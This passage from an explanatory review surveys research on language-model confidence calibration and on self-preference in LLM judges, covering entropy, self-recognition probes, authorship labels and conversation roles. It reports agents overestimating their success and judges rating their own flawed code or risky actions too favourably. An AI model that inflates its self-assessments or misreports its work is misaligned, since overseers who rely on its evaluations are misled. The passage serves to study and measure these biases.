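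One comparison method came close to the simulated case of calibration without information. On the maths problems, it had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508 with the larger model, so it gave nearly the same confidence to every answer. Finlay and colleagues' method did better, with an AUROC of 0.797. Even so, the smaller model's confidence changed little once it had an answer to judge. On the new subjects, it rose by an average of 5 points for correct answers and fell by 4 for wrong ones. Every test used the output format from training and excluded malformed replies, so the results cover only a change of subject matter. How the trained estimates respond to a different request for confidence remains unknown.

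### Long tasks and missing knowledge

Confidence is harder to judge for a finished piece of work than for a short answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. After finishing, agents running on Gemini estimated their chance of success at 77% on average, but their actual success rate was 22%.

Asking the agent to look for bugs in its work tended to give the best calibration, though the agent remained overconfident. The work being judged was the same for each request. The agent may have found real bugs, or the mention of bugs may have lowered all its estimates. Either would improve calibration in agents this overconfident, so distinguishing them would require a measure of how well the estimates separate correct from incorrect work, such as AUROC.

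Several frontier models became more overconfident as they progressed through multi-step tasks, and reasoning models did no better than others. Their overconfidence may grow because the context fills up with the model's own work, which looks like progress whether or not it is correct. When the prompt included earlier failures, some models' confidence estimates became more realistic, but others' did not.

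*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), built for the firm Artificial Analysis, tests whether current models can judge if they know a fact, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A model may decline to answer, so each reply shows whether it treats its knowledge as good enough. The firm's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses, rather than declines, when it fails to answer correctly. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from before and after the change are hard to compare.

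In September, before that change, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on the test, 44, according to Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was one point behind and had the highest accuracy, 67%. Even so, it failed to answer about a third of the questions correctly, and its hallucination rate matters for those questions.

A low hallucination rate doesn't prove good judgement, however. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in the same month, at 1%. A model that small knows few of the answers and can reach 1% by declining to answer almost every question.

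## How models recognise and favour text in their own style

Developers use language models as *judges* to score or compare the outputs of several models, because human graders are slow and expensive. The judge's own output is often among those it grades. A judge shows *self-preference* if it rates its own output higher than the quality warrants.

A model acting as judge can favour text in its own style even when nobody tells it who wrote what. It could easily have produced such a text itself, so it gives most of the words a high probability. This might lead it to recognise the text as its own and favour it for that reason, or the high probability might raise the grade directly, without recognition.

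### Surprise, entropy and perplexity

The *surprise* of a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token before reading it. A token with probability 1 has zero surprise, and one with probability 0.1 has a surprise of 2.3.

*Entropy* is the surprise a model should expect, on average, from the next token:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵥ ln *p*ᵥ

The sum runs over every possible next token *v*, and the unit is the *nat*. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.97, Sydney 0.02 and Melbourne 0.01 after "The capital of Australia is", the entropy is about 0.15 nats. If it gives four fruits a probability of 0.25 each after "My favourite fruit is", the entropy is 1.39 nats.

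*Perplexity* measures how well the model predicted a text that already exists. It is the exponential of the average surprise per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ₜ)

where *T* is the number of tokens. A three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a perplexity of 1.4. The same answer in another writer's words might have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a perplexity of 5.5. The model was then about as uncertain at each step as if it had been choosing between five or six equally likely tokens.

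### Lower entropy on a model's own text

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that, across several model families and sizes, a post-trained model's output entropy is three to four times lower on its own generations than on other text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text.

That comparison changes the kind of text and the chat format as well as the author. In a stricter test, Llama read answers that it and four other chat models had given to the same 20 prompts. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, whether they appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or outside the chat format, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. The pretrained version of Llama showed no such gap. To check whether Llama simply writes predictable prose that any model would continue confidently,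 the researchers also had five models read one another's answers. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers.

In these matched tests, the gap was much smaller than the headline ratio suggests. It was about zero for models with around 2 billion parameters and grew with model size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion.

To find when the gap appears in training, the researchers tested OLMo-3 32B, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage. The pretrained copy had essentially no gap. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, entropy was lower on the model's own text only when that text was in the assistant's turn. Elsewhere, entropy on its own text was higher than on other models' text. The gap spread to all three formats after the next stage, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse responses. Reinforcement learning on tasks with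 checkable answers then widened it. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor training on response pairs uses the model's own output, so the model can come to treat its own text differently without being trained on it.

The gap also depends on the persona. When all five models had system instructions to write and read as a pirate, or as a scientist, each still had the lowest entropy on its own text. But Llama's entropy on its own text rose when it wrote under one persona and read under another, so changing the system instructions can make a model's earlier text less familiar to it. Llama's entropy was lowest when it both wrote and read as the default assistant.

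To find out how familiar input lowers entropy, G. and Lindsey appended a single token to a fixed context and measured the entropy of the next prediction. With *S* for the token's surprise and *H* for the entropy before it, the relative change was roughly linear:

Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*

A token more surprising than expected raised the entropy. On web text *β* was close to zero, but in chat format it was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Entropy also fell when the researchers pushed the activations towards the pattern associated with low surprise, so surprise causes at least part of the effect. The effect may therefore not involve any judgement about authorship, since predictable input would lower entropy whoever wrote it.

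### Explicit reports use a different mechanism

In chat systems, a developer can *prefill* a reply by writing its first few words and leaving the model to continue. G. and Lindsey also had Llama answer a question, then asked it directly whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer.

Post-trained models often settle on a topic before they write the first word. When asked to think of a food, Llama chose the same one far more consistently than its pretrained version did. If Llama was going to write about pizza, a prefill of "Haggis is" conflicts with that plan. To test whether Llama's report relies on that conflict, the researchers replaced the numbers the network had stored while reading the user's question with those from a request to describe haggis. They left the visible text unchanged.

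In five kinds of prompt where Llama reliably detected prefills, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99. After the swap, that probability fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight kinds of prompt, the reverse swap made Llama label an answer as prefilled when it had written it without a prefill, but only if the researchers timed the swap correctly.

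The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. The model therefore seems to compare plan and text only when it has to give a verdict. The researchers then split the change made by the swap into two parts. The part along the directions for surprise and entropy left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect.

So Llama's answers about whether it wrote a text aren't based on the low surprise that makes its predictions more confident. A model could answer "no" about a text that it still processes as familiar, so that answer would be no evidence that its grade for the text is free of self-preference. A correct "yes" is equally weak evidence that recognition caused a high grade.

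However, the experiment covers only one model and short, simple prompts, and the model's report depends on a plan stored earlier in the same conversation. A judge that receives two essays in a new conversation has no such plan, so if it recognises its own essay, it must do so in some other way.

### Signatures in the activations

Models may recognise their own text through a trace of authorship in their activations. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four small models summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences, which leaves little room for style. They fed each summary back into the model that wrote it, averaged the activations over the tokens, and trained a linear probe to separate the model's summaries from human ones. For comparison, they sorted the same summaries by perplexity.

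When the original prompt was also in the context, the probe and perplexity both distinguished the model's own summaries from human ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs above 0.99 for Llama-3.1-8B. Without the prompt, the probe stayed at 0.99 but perplexity fell to 0.48, about the level of guessing. For Ministral-3-8B, perplexity fell to 0.32, which means that the human summaries were usually *less* surprising to the model than its own. The researchers suspect that Ministral had seen those summaries in training. Text can therefore be familiar to a model that didn't write it, and a judge that rewards familiarity should also reward human writing it has memorised.

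As with any probe, the model may not use the information the probe detects. This probe also only had to distinguish a model's text from human text, so it may partly detect machine writing in general.

In a second experiment, Ardoin and colleagues gave text an artificial signature by adding one of two random vectors to Llama-3.1-8B's activations while it wrote. They then gave the finished text to an unmodified copy of the model and trained a small classifier to identify the vector from the copy's activations. The classifier was right for 99.1% of texts before an automatic paraphrase and 89.3% after it, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy of a simpler method that needs no training fell from 84.6% to 77.8%. Paraphrasing thus removed some of the signature but left most of it. Because the signature was artificial, these figures don't show how much of a model's natural style would survive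 paraphrasing.

### Recognition and familiarity as causes of self-preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They showed pairs of news summaries to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In each pair, one summary was by the model itself and the other was by another model or a person. They asked the model which summary was better and, in a separate prompt, which one it had written. Without special training, GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. All three models favoured their own summaries.

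The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference increased roughly linearly with it. To check that quality wasn't driving recognition, they tested whether judges preferred summaries written by the fine-tuned models, and found no such preference.

The trend is suggestive, but Panickssery and colleagues accept that it doesn't prove causation. The recognition and preference scores both come from the same model choosing between the same two texts, so anything that makes its choices more decisive could move both. The researchers also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels or answering at random, and these models followed the same trend. They take this as a sign that the trend isn't a side effect of one kind of training, but one would also expect this result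 if a third factor controlled both scores.

How well models recognise their own text depends heavily on how they are asked. GPT-4 did well when comparing two summaries, but when shown one at a time it almost never claimed authorship, even of its own work. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports the same reluctance in most of the ten models it tested, and accuracy close to chance when they had to name the model behind a text. In earlier work by Davidson and colleagues, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, models asked to find their own answer picked the one they thought best. If that is common, recognition and preference will correlate because they are partly the same judgement. *AwarenessBench* (2026) treats self-recognition as attributing a text from its statistical regularities, with no memory of having written it.

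On the familiarity account, a judge can favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies and choose the better one. They defined bias as how often a judge agrees with people who preferred its reply, minus how often it agrees with people who preferred the other reply. For GPT-4, these rates were 94.5% and 42.5%, a bias of 0.52. In one example, a user wanted a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's reply, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

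To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of replies by the difference in their perplexity for the judge. Most judges favoured the less surprising (lower-perplexity) reply more strongly than people did. For four of the six judges in the main test, whether the favoured reply was the judge's own made no clear difference at a given perplexity gap. This is direct evidence that the bias comes from familiarity rather than authorship. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias, so the test excluded it.

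The figure of 0.52 could also partly reflect the quality of GPT-4's replies, which people preferred in 88% of the pairs where they had a preference. Any judge that knew only which reply came from the stronger model, and always chose it, would have the maximum bias of 1 on this measure. A bias counts as self-preference only if it exceeds what real quality differences and ordinary judging errors would produce.

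### Real differences in quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, corrected for quality with a panel of three other models, whose majority verdict served as a "gold" judgement. Their score is

bias = (win rate the judge gives its own answers) − (win rate the panel gives them).

When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, it slightly underrated them by the panel's standard. It gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, while the panel gave it 54.5%. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so a comparison of the two models' judgements alone would suggest that Qwen favoured itself. The panel is only an approximate standard, since it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs.

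Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether judges favour their own answers over others of similar quality. They had two strong models score answers out of 10 and kept only pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25. They compared how often a judge chose its own answer with a baseline from pairs that didn't include that answer. Self-preference remained in several of the 20 models they tested, including some of the most capable. Asking judges for separate verdicts on several aspects of quality reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

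*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank other judges gave that same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect.

### Difficulty in judging

Even after correcting for quality, a judge that can't tell good answers from bad can appear to favour its own. Suppose a very small model competes with a much stronger one, and its answers deserve to win 8% of the time. If it judges by flipping a coin, it picks its own answers 50% of the time, and Chen and colleagues' method records a bias of 42 points. They found 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest judge in their comparison, and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Some of that drop may reflect better judging.

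Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took questions on which the judge had given a wrong or inferior answer and measured the probability that it voted for that answer over a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and measured the vote again:

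excess = (vote for its own inferior answer) − (vote for another model's inferior answer)

On competition maths problems that it had got wrong, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answer 54% of the vote on average and other models' wrong answers about 34%. Its self-preference is therefore about 20 points, which is less severe than it looks from the 54% alone. The table shows the range of results.

| Judge | Task | Vote for its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' |
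|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Competition maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3% | 6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the experiments lost statistical significance. The result in the last row fits the recognition account especially poorly, because it comes from the same news-summary task that Panickssery and colleagues used and one of the models they tested. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries *less* often than for other models' inferior summaries. That result rests on 104 examples, and GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior.

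The 10.4% is an average over very different judges, some of which have a negative excess. It also probably understates the role of familiarity. If a judge favours any text that it finds easy to predict, it will favour some of the other models' answers too, and the control will subtract that preference along with ordinary mistakes. The remainder measures only how much more the judge favours its own answers than similar answers from other models.

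Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a much larger effect in one case. They asked judges whether code would pass specific tests, then checked the answers by running the code. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code on 38% of the tests it failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for code by unrelated models, a ratio of 20. The related model GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 6. For the other ten judges, the ratio was between 0.8 and 2.2, where 1 means no self-preference.

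GPT-5's code rarely failed, and strong programmers' mistakes are harder to spot. To allow for that, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5's code and a rival's had failed. Against three capable rivals, the ratio was still between 5 and 12, though with wide margins of error, so test difficulty can't explain most of the effect. Perhaps GPT-5 misreads a specification the same way when it writes a program and when it checks it. That would favour its own code even if it had no preference for its own style.

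Differences in judging skill may also explain why studies disagree about whether larger models show more self-preference. Chen and colleagues found less of it in larger models. Yang and colleagues excluded judges that couldn't tell clearly good answers from clearly bad ones, and found that more capable models often showed more self-preference. The self-preference that remains after Roytburg and colleagues' control also tends to be greater in larger models. Small models make many mistakes that don't consistently favour their own text, but a crude measure counts these as bias.

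### Phrasing and belief

To isolate style, researchers can change the wording and keep the content. Chen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in a pair in the same lively style. For the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1, measured bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 3.3 to 1.4 points in the 70-billion-parameter one, leaving about 40% of it in each case. The researchers checked that the rewriting changed the meaning very little, but it may have reduced differences in clarity or polish that had legitimately affected the verdicts.

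Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer questions about long reading passages and explain their choices. Each model then judged pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong. When the judge's own answer was the wrong one, its tendency to claim that answer as its own correlated with its tendency to prefer it (*r* = 0.63).

Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. The judges became worse at recognising their own text and chose their own wrong answers less often. Human raters considered the altered explanations as good as the originals, and the changes had much less effect on judges that hadn't written the explanations, so a loss of quality can't be the main reason for the shift. Restyling program code while keeping its behaviour had a similar effect.

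Mahbub and Feng expected a stronger change of style to reduce the bias further, so they had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, which put both answers in the judge's own style. Recognition and self-preference both rose instead. They conclude that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer whose content it agreed with, usually its own. The judge might also have done a poor job of paraphrasing answers it disagreed with, which would also have increased self-preference.

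In a further test, the judge's chosen option was paired with its competitor's reasoning, and the competitor's option with the judge's own. The three larger models became more likely to pick the competitor's correct option when it came with their own explanation, but the two smaller models did not. For the larger models, phrasing and line of argument could thus outweigh agreement with the final answer.

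These experiments separate two tendencies that "self-preference" usually combines. A judge may favour familiar wording, a surface feature that should not affect the grade. It may also favour a conclusion because it reached the same one earlier. Removing this second tendency completely would stop the judge from using its own view of what is correct, and when that view is right, it is what makes the judge useful.

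### Preference for a model's own family

If familiar wording affects judgements, judges should also favour the outputs of closely related models trained on similar data. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total, and no judge saw its own output.

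A judge may favour its own family's answers because they are better. Measured as the gap between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others, bias was 16 points for Qwen and zero for Yi, but these scores closely followed the quality of each family's answers (*r* = 0.95). Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' support for the same family's answers. Yi's answers won 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three, a lift of 7.6 points. The lift was also 7.6 points for Qwen, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

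Human ratings gave an independent check on quality. On comparisons where two annotators agreed, adding their verdict to a statistical model barely changed the same-family effect, whose coefficient went from 0.370 to 0.382. The annotators often disagreed, so subtle quality differences could remain unaccounted for.

The researchers also recorded the probability each judge assigned to each answer. Answers from the judge's own family averaged 0.69 nats of surprise per token, compared with 1.38 for other families, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. When the researchers added this likelihood to the statistical model, the same-family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116, about 39% of its original size, but remained statistically significant.

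That is the clearest support for the familiarity explanation since Wataoka and colleagues' original result, though Awuni and colleagues don't treat the reduction as proof of cause. Likelihood also depends on both phrasing and belief. A judge model assigns an answer high likelihood if it would have used the same words or made the same argument.

Pombal and colleagues tested the familiarity account by looking only at the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the self-preference ratio in that group would be 1. It was 1.48 for program code, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for simple formatting instructions, so familiarity is enough to explain the results for some tasks but not for code. The code results differed more sharply by recognition, with a ratio of 1.88 for outputs that judges identified as their own and 0.72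 for those they didn't. But judges may identify code as their own because they think it is correct, so the favourable verdict could be causing the recognition.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed generated text and found that self-preference was no longer significant after controls. The paper treats this as evidence against familiarity as an explanation for self-preference, because a judge's own selections should still be the most predictable to it.

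Even a modest family preference can change a ranking. In Awuni and colleagues' study, panels with a different mix of judges changed the winner or produced a tie in 18.5% of comparisons, relative to a panel with equal numbers from each family. When the two answers swapped places, judges reversed their verdict in 55.4% of cases. The researchers counted those reversals as ties, which cancels the effect of position but also hides any family preference in the same comparisons.

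## Effects of authorship labels, conversation roles and question framing

A model's judgement of a text can change even when the text stays the same. Suppose a user wants an essay checked. The user can tell the model that it wrote the essay, or that another model did. The essay can appear in the user's message or in one of the model's own earlier replies. The user can also ask whether the essay is accurate or whether it is inaccurate. In ordinary use, these differences occur together. For example, a user who asks "Are you sure your last answer is right?" identifies the model as the author, refers to its own turn and suggests doubt. Experimenters have to vary these factors separately to learn the effect of each.

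### Blind scoring of choices without prose

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, by Chae, Kim and colleagues, has models judge selections instead of writing, to separate style from quality. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 of 200 one-sentence story constraints as the most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times, giving 300 selections. All the models chose from the same sentences, so their selections could not contain their own phrasing.

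The selections still differed by model. A classifier that compared each selection with the five most similar ones identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. It identified every selection by GPT-5.5 but only 3 of the 30 by Mistral Large 3, whose choices were barely more consistent than random ones.

In the blind experiment, the same ten models scored all 300 selections three times each (9,000 runs), with no information about who had made them. They rated originality, coherence, "tellability" (whether the story would have a point worth telling) and "dimensionality" (whether the constraints give one another meaning) from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Grok 4.3 scored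 its own selections 0.67 points lower than other models' selections.

To allow for such differences, Chae and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model:

score = *β*₀ + *β* × self + *u*(judge) + *u*(selector) + *u*(selection) + error

Here "self" is 1 when the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The *u* terms account for how strict each judge is, how good each selecting model's choices are, and anything specific to a single selection. *β* is how much higher a judge scores its own selections than its strictness and their quality would predict.

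With all ten judges, *β* was +0.181 points. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, hardly distinguished between selections. On every dimension, at least 81% of their scores fell on two neighbouring numbers. Without these two judges, *β* was +0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

This drop occurred even though neither of the two judges seemed to favour itself. Llama's average score for its own selections was only 0.04 points above its average for the others, and Mistral's was 0.08 below. But if the other judges rated Llama's selections a full point below average, the statistical model would predict that Llama would too. Llama gives nearly everything the same score, so its scores for its own selections would be about a point above the prediction, and the model would count that point as self-preference. If each judge counts equally, Llama and Mistral must have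 contributed about 0.9 points each to raise the average from 0.003 over eight judges to 0.181 over ten. A weak judge can thus appear to favour itself here for the same reason as the coin-flipping judge in the studies of self-preference.

Chae and colleagues also ran a version that kept all ten judges but let the size of self-preference vary between them. The average stayed at 0.181, but its confidence interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, which includes zero. The standard deviation between judges was 0.41. This is evidence against a bias that all models share, but individual judges may still overrate or underrate their own selections by several tenths of a point.

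### The same selections under two labels

For the second experiment, the researchers made 40 pairs for each judge, matching one of its own selections with another model's selection that it had scored almost identically in the blind test. The judge scored each selection separately, sometimes with an opening line that called it "your own selection" and sometimes with one that said it was by "another language model". Half of these labels were false. The average scores across 4,800 runs were as follows.

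| Who made the selection | Score under the "own" label | Score under the "another model" label |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The main finding is that the label changed the score by about 0.43 points, in the same direction for all ten judges. The true source made almost no difference, but this is mostly because the researchers had paired selections that each judge already scored alike. The similar scores confirm that the pairing worked, but they are not further evidence against self-preference.

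Averaged over the ten judges, scores were about 0.15 points higher than the blind scores when work was labelled as the judge's own and about 0.28 points lower when it was credited to another model. The lower scores therefore made up roughly two-thirds of the gap between the two labels. Six judges shifted their scores in both directions. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own but barely changed them for work credited to others, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work credited to others.

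Chae and colleagues repeated the labelling with 90 full-length research proposals, after one model had rewritten them all in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale. Relative to the length of each scale, that is about a third of the effect on story selections. Scores for novelty and excitement also rose, but the feasibility score fell by 0.12 points. Simple favouritism can't explain that drop. The judges may have treated more novel ideas as harder to carry out.

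### Stated authorship in other experiments

The labels in these experiments were anonymous because model names can themselves affect judgements. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf and colleagues (2025) had versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge one another's blog posts with true names, false names or no names. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model had written the post. False names moved preference scores by up to 50 percentage points. In a test with named models, Claude would seem to overrate its own posts and Gemini to underrate its own, though both may only be repeating how their training text describes the two products.

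Stated authorship doesn't always matter this much. *The Quiet Bundling*, an essay in the newsletter Free Systems, describes a test in which two coding agents graded 25 Python snippets randomly credited to Claude, OpenAI's Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Neither agent meaningfully favoured its own company's name. Anthropic has measured how much higher its models rate a transcript when told that Claude wrote it. The difference was under 0.2 points out of 10 for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, but larger for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's test report on Mythos Preview.

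Telling a model that it wrote an argument can also make it more likely to abandon a correct answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer exam questions, then challenged each correct answer with an argument for a wrong option that the same model had been instructed to write in another session. The models abandoned their correct answers 48.7% of the time when the prompt named no author, and 55.7% of the time when it added that the model itself had produced the reasoning earlier. The increase was 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B and 7.0 for GPT-5.1.

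This fits the idea that models give extra weight to work they are told is their own. But no version of the prompt credited the argument to someone else, so any named source might have had the same effect. The added sentence also changed more than the prompt's presentation, because being told that it had once argued for a different answer to the same question gives the model a reason for doubt.

### Content in the model's own turn

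A chat transcript marks each turn as the user's or the assistant's, so a text's position implies who wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested how this affects models' judgements, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the main task, a model wrote a patch for a real software bug and rated the patch's correctness out of ten. In other tasks, models rated the security risk of code, the risk of an action such as forwarding a confidential email, or the harmfulness of a story.

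The researchers compared three formats. In the baseline, the patch appeared in the user's message in a new conversation, with no author named. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's earlier reply and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and the rating in a single reply.

Ratings were often more favourable in the two formats that implied authorship, especially for bad work. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in these formats, its ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones. Its AUROC for telling working patches from failing ones was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document as 9 or 10 in the baseline and 0 when the action appeared as its own. Reversals in the other direction were five to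 ten times less common. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4, a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce the effect.

To check whether these shifts occur for any text in the assistant's turn, the researchers put one model's patches into another model's earlier turn. The gap between the baseline and previous-turn formats was usually largest when the rater had written the patch. Claude Sonnet 4 still had an AUROC of 0.99 with GPT-5's patches in its own turn. When a set of fixed essays appeared as their own, three of ten models judged the content less harmful and seven judged it more harmful. The average shift ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B. However, some fixed computer-use scenarios also got gentler ratings.

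In a LessWrong discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, one commenter asked how much of the effect comes from having the rated content in the context twice, and how much from the steps preceding it. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because it would affect another model's patch just as much. The preceding steps are harder to rule out, since only a model's own patch follows naturally from how that model would have approached the task.

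Two other studies compare an identical text in different positions or under different authors, with results that at first seem to conflict with the cross-model comparison. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and defined a blind spot as

1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message).

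Tsui planted errors in user messages and in models' own replies, and measured the "blind spot" as the relative drop in the correction rate from the former to the latter. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message and 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. The position of the errors therefore had a large effect even though the models hadn't written them.

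The difference in task probably explains this. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating, which requires the model to assess the text. Tsui didn't ask the models to check anything, and a model partway through its own reply can continue without doing so. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so much of it seems to occur because models don't start checking. Reasoning models, whose training text often includes this kind of reconsideration, had little or no blind spot. The role still had some effect of its own. When Tsui shifted the activations in two small models' replies towards the pattern found when the error was in the user's message, the models corrected more errors.

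In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then let it reconsider, often after advice from a fictitious second model. They either left its first answer visible or masked it with "xx". The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it, computed from token probabilities, by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

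When the prompt credited the visible answer to a different model of similar size, the effect disappeared: the model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. The model should instead give more weight to another model's answer, which is at least partly independent, than to its own earlier answer, which came from knowledge it still has and tells it nothing new. In a separate test with trivially easy questions, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the visible answer with a wrong one, and the model corrected it 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying what it saw.

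The answer in this experiment was a single letter, which has no style, so position and wording were the model's only clues to who had chosen it. A code patch gives many more clues, and the model may be less likely to treat a patch as its own if it reads like another programmer's work. That would explain why the previous-turn format had so little effect on other models' patches.

### Why the two main studies seem to disagree

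Chae and colleagues found that telling a model who wrote something changes the scores it gives. Khullar and colleagues report very little effect. They put an insecure patch in the user's message and told the model that the patch was its own, that it was another model's, or nothing about who wrote it. The model's average ratings under these conditions typically stayed within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale.

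The numbers are compatible. Half a point is small compared with the shifts that Khullar and colleagues saw in the model's own turn, but it is more than twice the 0.20 points that labels added to research proposals. Chae and colleagues had matched pairs and thousands of repeated scores, so they could detect an effect that would look like noise in Khullar and colleagues' study.

The material being judged also matters. The tellability of 20 story constraints has no answer key, so a judge has little evidence to weigh against a hint about the author. Whether a patch contains a security flaw is a more definite question, and the null result in *The Quiet Bundling* also comes from code.

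The studies differ most on whether actual authorship matters. It did not change the label effect on story selections, but it had a large effect on ratings of patches. The story judges always read the selections in the prompt, never as their own earlier reply, so their scores can't show the effect of conversation roles. The selections also contained no prose that a judge could find familiar. In the patch experiment, the largest shifts occurred only when the model's own text appeared in the assistant's turn. G. and Lindsey's entropy measurements are consistent with this, since entropy was lower for a model's own text than for other models' text and the gap was widest in the assistant's turn. Nobody has tested whether the lower entropy causes the more lenient ratings.

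### Questions that invite yes or no

*Acquiescence* is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Survey researchers have long observed it in people, and *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in 14 models acting as judges. Each model answered two opposite questions about each item, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A consistent judge answers yes to one and no to the other. The tasks covered truthfulness, toxicity, grammar and *jailbreaks*, where the judge decides whether a chatbot's reply gives concrete help with a prohibited goal.

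The table shows how often four of the judges gave contradictory answers. The last column is the share of "yes" answers over both wordings minus 50%, in percentage points. A consistent judge scores zero, because it answers yes to half of the questions.

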